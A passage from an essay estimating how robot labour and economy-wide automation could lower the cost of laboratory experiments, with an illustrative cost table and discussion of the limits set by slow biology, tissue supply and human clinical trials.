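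Many of the machines need not be humanoid. *Toward deep automation* criticises the idea that humanoids will simply replace people in factories, and Davidson and Hadshar also expect many kinds of machines that make parts for one another. A laboratory might also gain more from cheap, specialised instruments than from a humanoid.

### What laboratories would gain

Binder estimates that robots and computing could eventually replace a worker for roughly 8% of the current wage. For a technician who costs $40 an hour, that would be $3.20 an hour. The next table applies this rate to the $1,000 experiment, assuming that labour accounts for $200 of the $300 spent on materials and $50 of the $100 spent on equipment. In the last column, robots also do the mining, refining and manufacturing, and everything except direct labour falls to a tenth of its price.

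| Cost (invented split) | Today | Robots in laboratories and at their suppliers | Robots throughout the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | $200 | about $0 | about $0 |
| Handwork | $400 | $32 | $32 |
| Labour in materials | $200 | $16 | $16 |
| Raw ingredients | $100 | $100 | $10 |
| Equipment | $100 | $54 | $9 |
| Total | $1,000 | $202 | $67 |

At $67, an experiment would cost about a fifteenth of what it does today. Many groups could then afford nearly every test they considered worthwhile, and could try combinations side by side instead of one after another. The price of reasoning has recently fallen that much in less than two years, but the price of an experiment would fall that far only after capable robots arrived, several years of construction passed and the boom in prices ended. Better technology could lower the price further, but Binder's main calculation leaves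 that out.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that some kinds of technology might not advance faster until the industrial explosion is under way, because researchers need physical infrastructure for their experiments. Laboratories could therefore spend years with plenty of ideas but scarce, expensive equipment before robots built more of it.

Robots would help much less with experiments that depend on slow biology. They could feed animals and clean cages cheaply, but three rounds of mouse lifespan studies would still take about 7.5 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 180-fold in that time. Laboratories could study many more drugs at once, but each project would take nearly as long as before.

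Making manual lab work cheaper also doesn't make a test more representative of patients. If robots made both a cell-line test and a human-tissue test ten times cheaper, the tissue test would still give better value wherever it does now. The supply of tissue might not keep up with demand, though, because it comes from donors or from cells that take time to grow.

Trials in people would change least. Even if laboratory work were free, each approved drug would still require nearly $1 billion of direct spending on trials, according to the 2016 estimate of drug costs. AI could take over much of the paperwork and robots could process the samples, but Binder expects human services to become expensive relative to manufactured goods. If patients and regulators still want doctors and nurses to run trials, staff time could become a larger part of the cost. Trials for rare diseases would also still have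 few eligible patients, and a trial that measures survival after five years would still take at least that long.
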